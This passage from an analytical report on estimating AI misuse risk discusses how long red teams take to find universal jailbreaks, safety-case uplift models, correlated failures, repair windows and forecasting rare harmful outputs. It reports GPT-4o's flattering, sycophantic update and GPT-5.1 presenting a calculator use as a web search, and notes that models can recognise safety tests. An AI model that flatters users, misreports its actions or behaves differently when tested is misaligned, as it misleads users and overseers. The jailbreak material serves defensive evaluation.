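Skill and persistence may also be correlated. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled enough to find a bypass in 20 hours, nobody else can find one, and 10% of attackers will persist for 20 hours. Then 1% of attackers succeed if the two traits are independent, but 10% succeed if the persistent attackers are exactly the skilled ones. An analyst who measures skill with a red team (a group hired to attack the system) and persistence with a separate survey cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

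### When assuming independence overstates the risk

Some tests give a chance of success per attempt instead of hours. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the attempts are perfectly correlated, they either all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 0.001. Assuming independence therefore raises the estimate here by a factor of more than 600. The same assumption also raised the estimate for alternative paths in SaferAI's formula, but lowered it for three safeguards in a row.

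Real attempts fall between these extremes. Suppose 1 attacker in 100 has a method that works one time in ten, and the others have no method that works. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts each, only 1% of attackers have succeeded, and further attempts won't help the rest.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.003 over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.86, higher than under independence. A test of first attempts would give 0.001 in all of these cases.

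The developer can distinguish them by letting each tester make many attempts and plotting the share who have succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the share after ten is almost ten times the share after one. A curve that flattens early suggests a few testers have a working method and the others are stuck, while one that steepens suggests the testers are learning.

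Account monitoring can protect the assistant by limiting the number of attempts, even if it never detects the successful one. If each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, but only 2% if the account is suspended after 20 failures. How much this helps depends on how long it takes to open another account.

### A safety case based on effort

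A developer can decide how much effort is enough only if it knows what risk remains at each level of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, describes this problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes a method it developed with outside researchers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present the full method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

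Their hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Red-team members then try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order and any wording. They can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and bypasses for sale online. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-team member showing how many requests they had gotten fulfilled after each hour of work.

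Suspending testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures that safeguard separately. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty for each loss. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes five hours and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 15 hours to the tester's time.

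The testers' motivation matters as much as their skill, because a red team that gives up early makes the safeguards look strong. In the safety case, the developer pays a bonus for success, hires nobody who owns shares in the company, and drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

### The uplift model

The next step converts hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success,

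where the average is taken over how long different attackers are willing to work. The developer does this for three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the assistant with safeguards. The uplift that remains is the third result minus the first. (The formula printed in the paper for the first situation uses the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

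Experts estimate how many attempts there will be, how much harm each success would cause, how long attackers will work, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI. Tests of the model's abilities help the experts estimate how that chance would grow with an unguarded assistant, and how many requests a novice would make each day. The red team estimates how much time attackers would lose to the safeguards.

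The calculation treats safeguards only as a delay. If four weeks of work with the unguarded assistant gives a 0.5% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another eight weeks, then an attacker needs 12 weeks to reach 0.5%. The table applies this to 100 hypothetical attempts a year. It also assumes that getting past the safeguards adds 28 weeks to an attempt that would take 12 weeks with the unguarded assistant.

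| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.075 | 1.35 | 0.225 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.275 successes a year, and the safeguards reduce that to 0.15. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the remaining uplift is $1.5 million a year, which the developer can compare with its threshold. Two-thirds of that uplift comes from the 12-week attackers, so making the safeguards take too long for them to defeat would help more than anything aimed at the five most persistent attackers.

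### Monitoring and response after release

An effort estimate becomes outdated as soon as someone finds an easier bypass, and far more people search for one after release than before. Clymer and colleagues therefore make three policies part of the argument. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, it keeps the red team working for months at a time, with access to anything that appears online. If the estimate is heading towards the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

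They chose one month arbitrarily but show how to check such a figure. In a simulation with example inputs, a universal bypass, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices still need weeks or months to finish their projects. It crosses the threshold after three months, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare.

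This margin disappears for harms that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. The margin also depends on the developer hearing about the bypass. In the same simulation, a one-month response comes too late if the first person to find the bypass stays quiet for ten weeks.

### What the safety case assumes about attackers

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. The first four are that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts per year is spread evenly over time, that the attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes. The other two are that attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they benefit from only a fixed number of requests a day. Clymer and colleagues say some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer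 can make each one conservative.

Assuming that attempts are independent introduces little error here, because correlation between them changes the chance of a very bad year but not the average number of successes.

Holding the number of attempts constant is more serious, because it leaves out any new attackers drawn by a universal bypass. If attempts doubled after the bypass became known, the risk would cross the threshold in less than three months. A developer could rerun the simulation with more attempts to find out how much sooner.

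The assumption about requests can also be wrong in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who cannot get an answer from the assistant may look it up elsewhere and use the assistant only for questions it will answer. The red team's curve would then overstate the delay.

Finally, the calculation covers only novices. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant gives skilled groups little extra help, which will often be difficult for hacking in particular. For a skilled group, the developer would need different estimates of success, time and damage, and a red team at least as capable as the group.

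### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest published comparison of attackers' effort. The Institute's experts tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. On the first, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal bypass that was already public. On the second, they had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours. Both bypasses extracted forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

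Seven hours is a short time for a determined attacker, and the Institute had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested. But its testers were specialists, and the Institute expected novices to take far longer. It also warned that getting a model to comply does not prove that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

The results vary widely by subject. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that testers needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. An event tree for fraud or hacking should not use an effort figure from biology, where developers have invested most.

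Cyber safeguards have since received more attention. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the Institute's testers found a universal bypass in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

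Each of these times comes from one search, so luck plays a large part. If the chance of finding a bypass is constant, a single success after seven hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is still informative because the easier bypass was already public.

### Results from developers in 2026

Developers have started to report longer tests in which nobody found a universal bypass. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a public bounty programme in which outsiders made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that they found no universal bypass, but did find two bypasses that worked only for particular, simpler tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none.

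For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, which spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers found no universal bypass and never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they obtained one, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. An analyst should still ask whether the test counts combinations of models as successes, since real attackers can use more than one.

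Anthropic also uses an automated attacker, which can send the model up to 400 messages per task. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks it and can return to an earlier point to try something else, so it resembles a learning attacker more closely than a fixed set of requests does. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5. The test does not measure how well either model would resist someone who sent 4,000 messages.

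If a bypass took 25 hours on average, testers would still find nothing in 74 hours about 5% of the time, so finding nothing in 74 hours does not show that the average is at least 74 hours. For 1,000 hours without a bypass, the same calculation gives an average of about 330 hours. The table converts these averages into branch probabilities for hypothetical attackers who give up at a rate of 0.075 per hour, assuming they are as skilled as the testers.

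| Average time to find a bypass | Branch probability |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (the Institute's first model) | 0.99 |
| 7 hours (the Institute's second model) | 0.66 |
| 25 hours (lowest plausible average for Fable 5.1) | 0.35 |
| 330 hours (lowest plausible average for Fable 5) | 0.04 |

The last two rows are cautious upper limits, and less skilled attackers would have a lower chance of success. The two rows do not show that Fable 5 was safer than its successor, because Anthropic's two tests differed in length and design. The 330-hour figure also assumes that everyone's hours are interchangeable, but if 500 people spent two hours each, none of them learned what one person could learn in 100 hours.

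Even the 74-hour test was shorter than two 40-hour working weeks, the minimum that Clymer and colleagues count as an attempt, so it provides little direct evidence about attackers who would work for months. The system card also does not state how many people shared the 74 hours or how experienced they were. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the results of both tests are for earlier versions.

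### Effort measured in money

Testing organisations can express an attacker's effort as a cost in money, which makes models easier to compare. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) tested four models from different companies with the same automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts. It defined a universal bypass as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would pay to find one.

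Finding a universal bypass for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all subjects and $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Almost anyone serious about causing harm can afford $58, so the cost of finding a bypass should hardly reduce the branch probability for Grok 4.5. A novice, as Clymer and colleagues define one, could also afford $14,000, although few would spend half their budget on one step. These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal bypasses. FAR.AI also held back some known attacks, so the true cost could be lower than its estimates.

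### What counts as a success

Effort figures are comparable only if the tests define success the same way. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the published answers and that the others contained only general information already available, as Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Someone counting any forbidden answer might have recorded a success within days, while Anthropic recorded none. For an event tree, an answer should count as a success only if it gets the attacker to the next step.

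A more serious report followed within three days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This is another fixed-set block rate, so it measures how well the repair works against one technique, not how many hours someone would need to find a different one.

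The Amazon bypass also took much more work to discover than to use once someone knew how. In a draft scale for rating bypasses, published in July 2026, Anthropic scores these separately, as how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. The first attacker has to find the bypass and then use it, but anyone who learns the method from that person can skip the search until the developer repairs the fault. A branch probability based on the full search time therefore applies only while the bypass remains unknown.

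## Calculating the harm when every deployment shares one flaw

Multiplying the risk from one deployment by the number of deployments gives the average number of failures a year, but not how much worse a bad year could be.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose a million deployments each have a probability of 0.001 of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about 1,000 fail each year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year is from the average) of about 32. If instead one flaw, present in every copy of the model, determines whether they all fail, there are no failures with probability 0.999 and a million with probability 0.001. The average is still 1,000 failures a year, but no single year has close to that number.

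For cases in between, let N be the number of deployments, p the probability that each one fails, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two. The correlation is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent failures. The bracket adds the effect of correlation between every pair of deployments. A million deployments form about 500 billion pairs, so even a weak correlation within each pair has a large total effect. A ρ of 0.01 raises the standard deviation a hundredfold, even though knowing that one deployment has failed raises the probability that another has failed from 0.1% to only about 1.1%.

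| | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 3,160 | 31,600 |
| Equivalent number of independent deployments | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |

The last row gives the equivalent number of independent deployments, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the failure rate of a million deployments varies from year to year as much as that of about 100 independent ones. Adding another million would hardly make the rate steadier, because the equivalent number can't rise above 1/ρ.

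The correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst year is. In one world, a shared flaw causes about 11,000 failures one year in 11 and none in the other years. In another, a flaw causes about 317,000 failures one year in 10,000, and about 968 deployments fail in every other year. Both worlds average 1,000 failures a year and have a correlation of 0.01. It is therefore better to estimate directly how often a shared flaw appears and what share of deployments it would disable.

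### When the average is enough

A developer needs only the average if every failure costs about the same and the developer can pay for any number of them. For example, a company choosing between two repairs for a fault that leads to $50 refunds can compare the average yearly cost, as long as a bad year wouldn't bankrupt it.

When emergency capacity is limited, a shared flaw can raise the average harm even if the average number of failures stays the same. For example, a response team might be able to handle 2,000 failures a year, with each failure costing $1,000 if the team handles it and $10,000 if it doesn't. With independent failures, the team handles every failure and the average cost is $1 million a year. With a fully shared flaw, 998,000 failures go unhandled in the one bad year in 1,000, and the average cost is about $10 million a year.

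Thresholds also depend on the tail, the rare years with the most failures. A regulator might require that fewer than 5,000 deployments fail in at least 99% of years. Independent failures easily meet this rule, and the world with 11,000 failures one year in 11 violates it. The fully shared flaw also meets it, because its million failures happen only one year in 1,000. To catch such a flaw, the regulator would need a second limit for rarer years.

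Sharing a flaw can also reduce risk. If each deployment fails with probability p = 0.001 and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, a catastrophe is almost certain across a million independent deployments. If a fully shared flaw makes them all fail together, the probability is only 0.001. This comparison assumes that p is fixed, but attackers change it.

### Why attackers look harder for shared flaws

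A flaw that works in every deployment is worth more to attackers than one that works in a single product, so they will spend more effort looking for it. For example, a flaw might take 10,000 hours to find on average, and attackers might together search for 10 hours a year per deployment it would open. With 10 deployments, they search for 100 hours a year, which gives them about a 1% chance of finding the flaw and compromises an average of 0.1 deployments a year. With 1,000 deployments, they search for 10,000 hours, the chance rises to 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63, and the average rises to 632. The expected harm is more than 6,000 times as large with only 100 times as many deployments.

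In this model, expected harm grows with the square of the number of deployments while discovery is unlikely, and in proportion to that number once discovery is nearly certain. Attackers can also start searching suddenly. If a bypass costs $14,000 to find and earns $10 from each deployment, attackers who want a profit won't look for it until about 1,400 deployments share the flaw. A clean record from a product's first year, when it had few customers, is therefore weak evidence about how safe it will be in its third year.

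A widely used model also attracts more researchers who report flaws instead of exploiting them. If they are as skilled as the attackers and search for as many hours, they will find about half of the flaws first. An analyst can include this effect in the calculation, but should check that the developer fixes the reported flaws before someone else finds them.

### The repair window

The harm from a bypass also depends on the repair window, the time between its first use and its removal from all deployments. The hosted assistant from the earlier sections faces 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year, or about 2.74 a day. Suppose attackers discover two bypasses a year, each of which defeats all three safeguards and stays usable for 10 days. If every attempt during those 20 days uses the bypass and succeeds, the total is

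2 × 10 × 2.74 ≈ 55 successes a year.

The tree with three independent safeguards gave one success a year. If news of each bypass increases attempts fivefold while the bypass works, the total is 274 successes a year.

Halving the repair window reduces the total by as much as preventing one of the two bypasses, and may be easier. The developer can separately measure how long it takes to notice a bypass, build a repair and install it everywhere. A faster repair team won't help much if bypasses go unnoticed for eight of the ten days.

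These totals are averages too. If bypasses appear at random at a rate of two a year, about 14% of years have none and another 14% have four or more. With the fivefold rise in attempts, four bypasses would give about 550 successes.

Harm can grow faster than the length of the repair window, because news of a bypass takes time to spread. If 2.74 people try the bypass on the first day, twice as many on the second, three times as many on the third and so on, a 10-day window gives about 151 successes and a 20-day window about 575. In that case, a developer that records only the average length of its repair windows will underestimate the harm.

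The harm depends more on the slowest deployment to be repaired than on the average one. Other companies may keep running an old version of the assistant because an update could break their products. If 90% of deployments are repaired in 10 days and the rest take 60, well-informed attackers move to the unrepaired ones. If attempts continue at the normal rate, one bypass then leads to about 164 successes instead of 27.

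Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot update or delete those copies, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version. The repair window therefore lasts as long as anyone has a copy. If the assistant's weights were public, one bypass could let all 1,000 attempts succeed every year from then on.

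Someone with the weights may not need to search for a bypass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of five open models to study rare harmful answers. They added a fixed set of numbers to each model's internal calculations, which requires no further training. The harm estimate for released weights therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life, and the event tree for released weights should leave out the classifier and account monitoring on the developer's servers.

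### Three accidents with a shared cause

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and it had the same default personality for all of them.

The timeline in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a rare measurement of a repair window. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and discovering the problem took more than half of that time. Users could see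 this fault in ordinary conversation, and the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so a bypass whose users keep quiet could easily last longer.

The cause also matters for event trees. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its early assessment, combining them had weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check. A trial with a small group of users didn't catch the fault because those users liked the new version, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

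The second accident, which didn't involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the disruption lasted for days because crashed machines often needed someone to repair them by hand. An AI model on the developer's own servers is easier to restore. Copies of a model on customers' machines are more like CrowdStrike's software, because withdrawing a bad version doesn't repair copies already installed.

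Sending an update to 1% of machines first would have limited the damage, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. But as OpenAI's trial shows, a small first release catches only faults that appear quickly and that somebody is measuring, so it offers little protection against a bypass nobody has discovered yet.

France's nuclear fleet, built to a few standard designs, is the best comparison for the harm a precaution can cause. In late 2021, the operator, EDF, found stress corrosion, a form of cracking in metal under strain, in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant. It shut down all four reactors of that design and later found similar cracks in reactors of another design. No pipe had broken, but EDF shut down many reactors at once for inspections and repairs because they might share the flaw, which helped reduce France's nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest level in more than 30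 years.

An AI developer that discovers a serious flaw may have to choose between leaving every deployment running and stopping them all. If hospitals or power companies depend on the model, an event tree should include the harm from stopping it. With a standard design, though, a repair that works in one reactor or one copy of a model should also work in the others.

These accidents can show how far a shared flaw reaches and how long recovery takes, but not how often attackers will find one, because none of them involved an attacker. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5 is closer to the case of an attacker finding a shared flaw, because many products used the model. But the researchers reported it, so the case doesn't provide a count of the attacks it might have allowed.

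### Why companies choose the same model

Businesses have good reasons to build on the most reliable model they can find, even if this gives them all the same weakness. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this conflict in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either an algorithm available to both or its own human evaluator, and the two evaluators make independent mistakes. One firm hires its top-ranked candidate, and then the other hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

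If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice instead of an independent evaluation. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but that the two together can hire worse candidates than if both had used their less accurate evaluators. This can happen without the algorithm failing. Spiro describes the broader worry as local biases becoming structural ones that no single institution can escape by diversifying.

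The same conflict of incentives applies to AI safeguards, although the theorem concerns hiring and doesn't give a failure rate for them. For example, ten hospitals might be choosing software to sort emergency patients. The best product fails on 1 day in 100, while ten weaker products each fail on 2 days in 100, independently of one another. Each hospital halves its own failures by choosing the best product. But the hospitals may be able to take one another's patients as long as no more than five of them have a failure on the same day. More than five fail together on about 1 day in 80 million if each uses a different one of the weaker products, compared with 1 day in 100, when all ten fail, if they all use the best one.

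Using a variety of models makes failures smaller but more frequent. If the million deployments ran ten unrelated models in equal numbers, and each model had a 0.001 chance per year of a flaw that disabled all its copies, the average would still be 1,000 failures a year. At least one model would fail in about one year in 100 instead of one in 1,000, but this would usually disable 100,000 deployments instead of a million. Whether that is better depends on the emergency capacity and thresholds discussed above.

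As with safeguards from different vendors, AI systems from several suppliers may be less varied than they seem. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that apparently separate AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. *AI Resilience* (2026), the university's announcement of the report, adds that this could let failures spread through whole industries. A company can check for some of this overlap by asking each supplier which model and cloud provider it uses.

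### Why insurers avoid shared losses

Insurance works when most customers don't claim in the same year. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim in a typical year, and $130 million is enough to cover the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the losses depend on one shared flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

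The expected loss is $10,000 per customer in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital when every customer shares the flaw. If keeping capital available costs 10% a year, the $30 million needed beyond expected claims adds $300 to each premium when losses are independent, while the $9.9 billion needed for a fully shared flaw adds $99,000. Few customers would pay nearly eleven times their expected loss, so an insurer would rather exclude the risk.

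Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated AI claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some specialist insurers offer AI cover, but their limits are only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

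Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, the Marketing AI Institute reports. In beta-factor terms, the insurer accepts the independent part of the risk and leaves the shared part with the customer. A company that uses an event tree to decide how much insurance to buy should calculate the two parts separately, because its policy may cover only one of them.

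The exclusions do not prove that AI losses are highly correlated. CSIS applies a standard test of insurability with nine criteria and finds that generative AI clearly fails three: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out about the customer. Only the first mainly concerns many losses happening at once. Insurers often don't know which models their customers run, so they couldn't calculate how many policies one flaw would affect even if they knew how often flaws occur. Asking every customer for the names and versions of its models would be an easy first step.

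*AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate the true total because some losses fall under policies for cyberattacks, directors' liability or general liability. One flaw could therefore lead to several claims from the same customer, as well as claims from many customers.

For the worst cases, CSIS proposes a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Under the Act, a reactor's own insurance pays first, and the other operators contribute if the damage exceeds it. This works because an accident at one plant usually leaves the others able to pay. An AI flaw might damage every contributor at once, so the government would probably have to pay a larger share.

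Legal restrictions can also affect every copy of a model at once. CSIS mentions the US export controls that restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026. A business that depends on a single model should include loss of access in its event tree, even though it isn't a failure of the model.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

All these calculations need an estimate of how often the model fails, but users send a popular model far more queries than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at large scale from a small test. For each test query, they estimated the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 counts as safe in most tests, but its elicitation probability may be 0.001.

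The method uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same fraction. They fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

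In an invented example, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. Shrinking it by a third for each further factor of ten gives this forecast:

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (test) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

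A developer that ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures. But among a million queries, it should expect at least one that causes a failure about once in every 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

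Most of these results measure the chance of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because that takes little compute. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities from whole answers with fewer samples. They sample from an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the original gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives them half the time, the harmful answers receive an average weight of 1/5,000. With 500 samples, the method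 can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models.

Angell and colleagues' results also show that a single answer is weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they asked each one 10,000 times. For another model, Phi-4, an ordinary paraphrase of one query raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Users who innocently reword a request may therefore find failures that the original test query would almost never reveal.

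OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. Before releasing a model, it takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), argues that ordinary safety tests are unrepresentative and that models can usually recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated traffic based on real conversations as a test about as often as it did real traffic.

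OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and sometimes by around a factor of ten. In a retrospective study, simulating deployment would have detected a flaw in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this to users as a search. Every copy did this, so it is a recent, though fairly harmless, example of one flaw appearing throughout a product.

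The simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would be rare for any one user, but on a service that handles a billion messages a day, it would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

Another approach, borrowed from structural engineering, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they find the length that the answers to 10% of prompts exceed, generate more prompts whose answers exceed it, find the length that 10% of those answers exceed, and continue. If three such steps are followed by a last one with a probability of 0.2, the chain rule from the event tree gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The method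 needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's weights. But the results come from artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Developers would also like to see realistic examples of a rare failure so they can judge how harmful it would be. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for producing such examples and found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do, even for behaviours as simple as profanity.

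These forecasts suit ordinary use better than attacks. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test and that nobody adapts them to the model's replies. They also checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. An attacker who shares a successful query breaks the first assumption. If 1,000 people learn the example query that succeeds 6.5% of the time, about 65 of them will succeed on the first try, and almost all of them will within 100 tries. Once a query is shared, the number of successes depends on how many people hear about it and how soon the developer blocks it, so the analyst should switch to the repair-window calculation.

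## Deciding between an attack probability and a design basis threat

The hosted assistant's event tree starts with the number of attackers. For fraud or phishing, a developer can take that number from its own records, but it has no such records for a biological attack planned with a model's help. American nuclear plants have the same problem with terrorism, so their regulator, the NRC, sets a design basis threat (DBT), the specified attacker that every plant must be able to defeat.

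### The attackers that plants must defeat

The regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, contains two DBTs, one for sabotage that releases radioactivity and one for theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Power plants must defend against sabotage. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must defend against both.

In eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, the attackers may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have military training, know which equipment to destroy and are willing to die. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. Someone who works at the site may give them information, disable alarms or fight alongside them. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, an insider acting alone, and a cyberattack. The list for theft is almost identical.

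The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC shares these details with plant owners but keeps them from everyone else, because an attacker who knew them could bring a slightly larger force.

The DBT is less severe than the worst attack imaginable. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), the rule at 10 CFR 50.13, owners need not protect a plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), officials had worried that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida.

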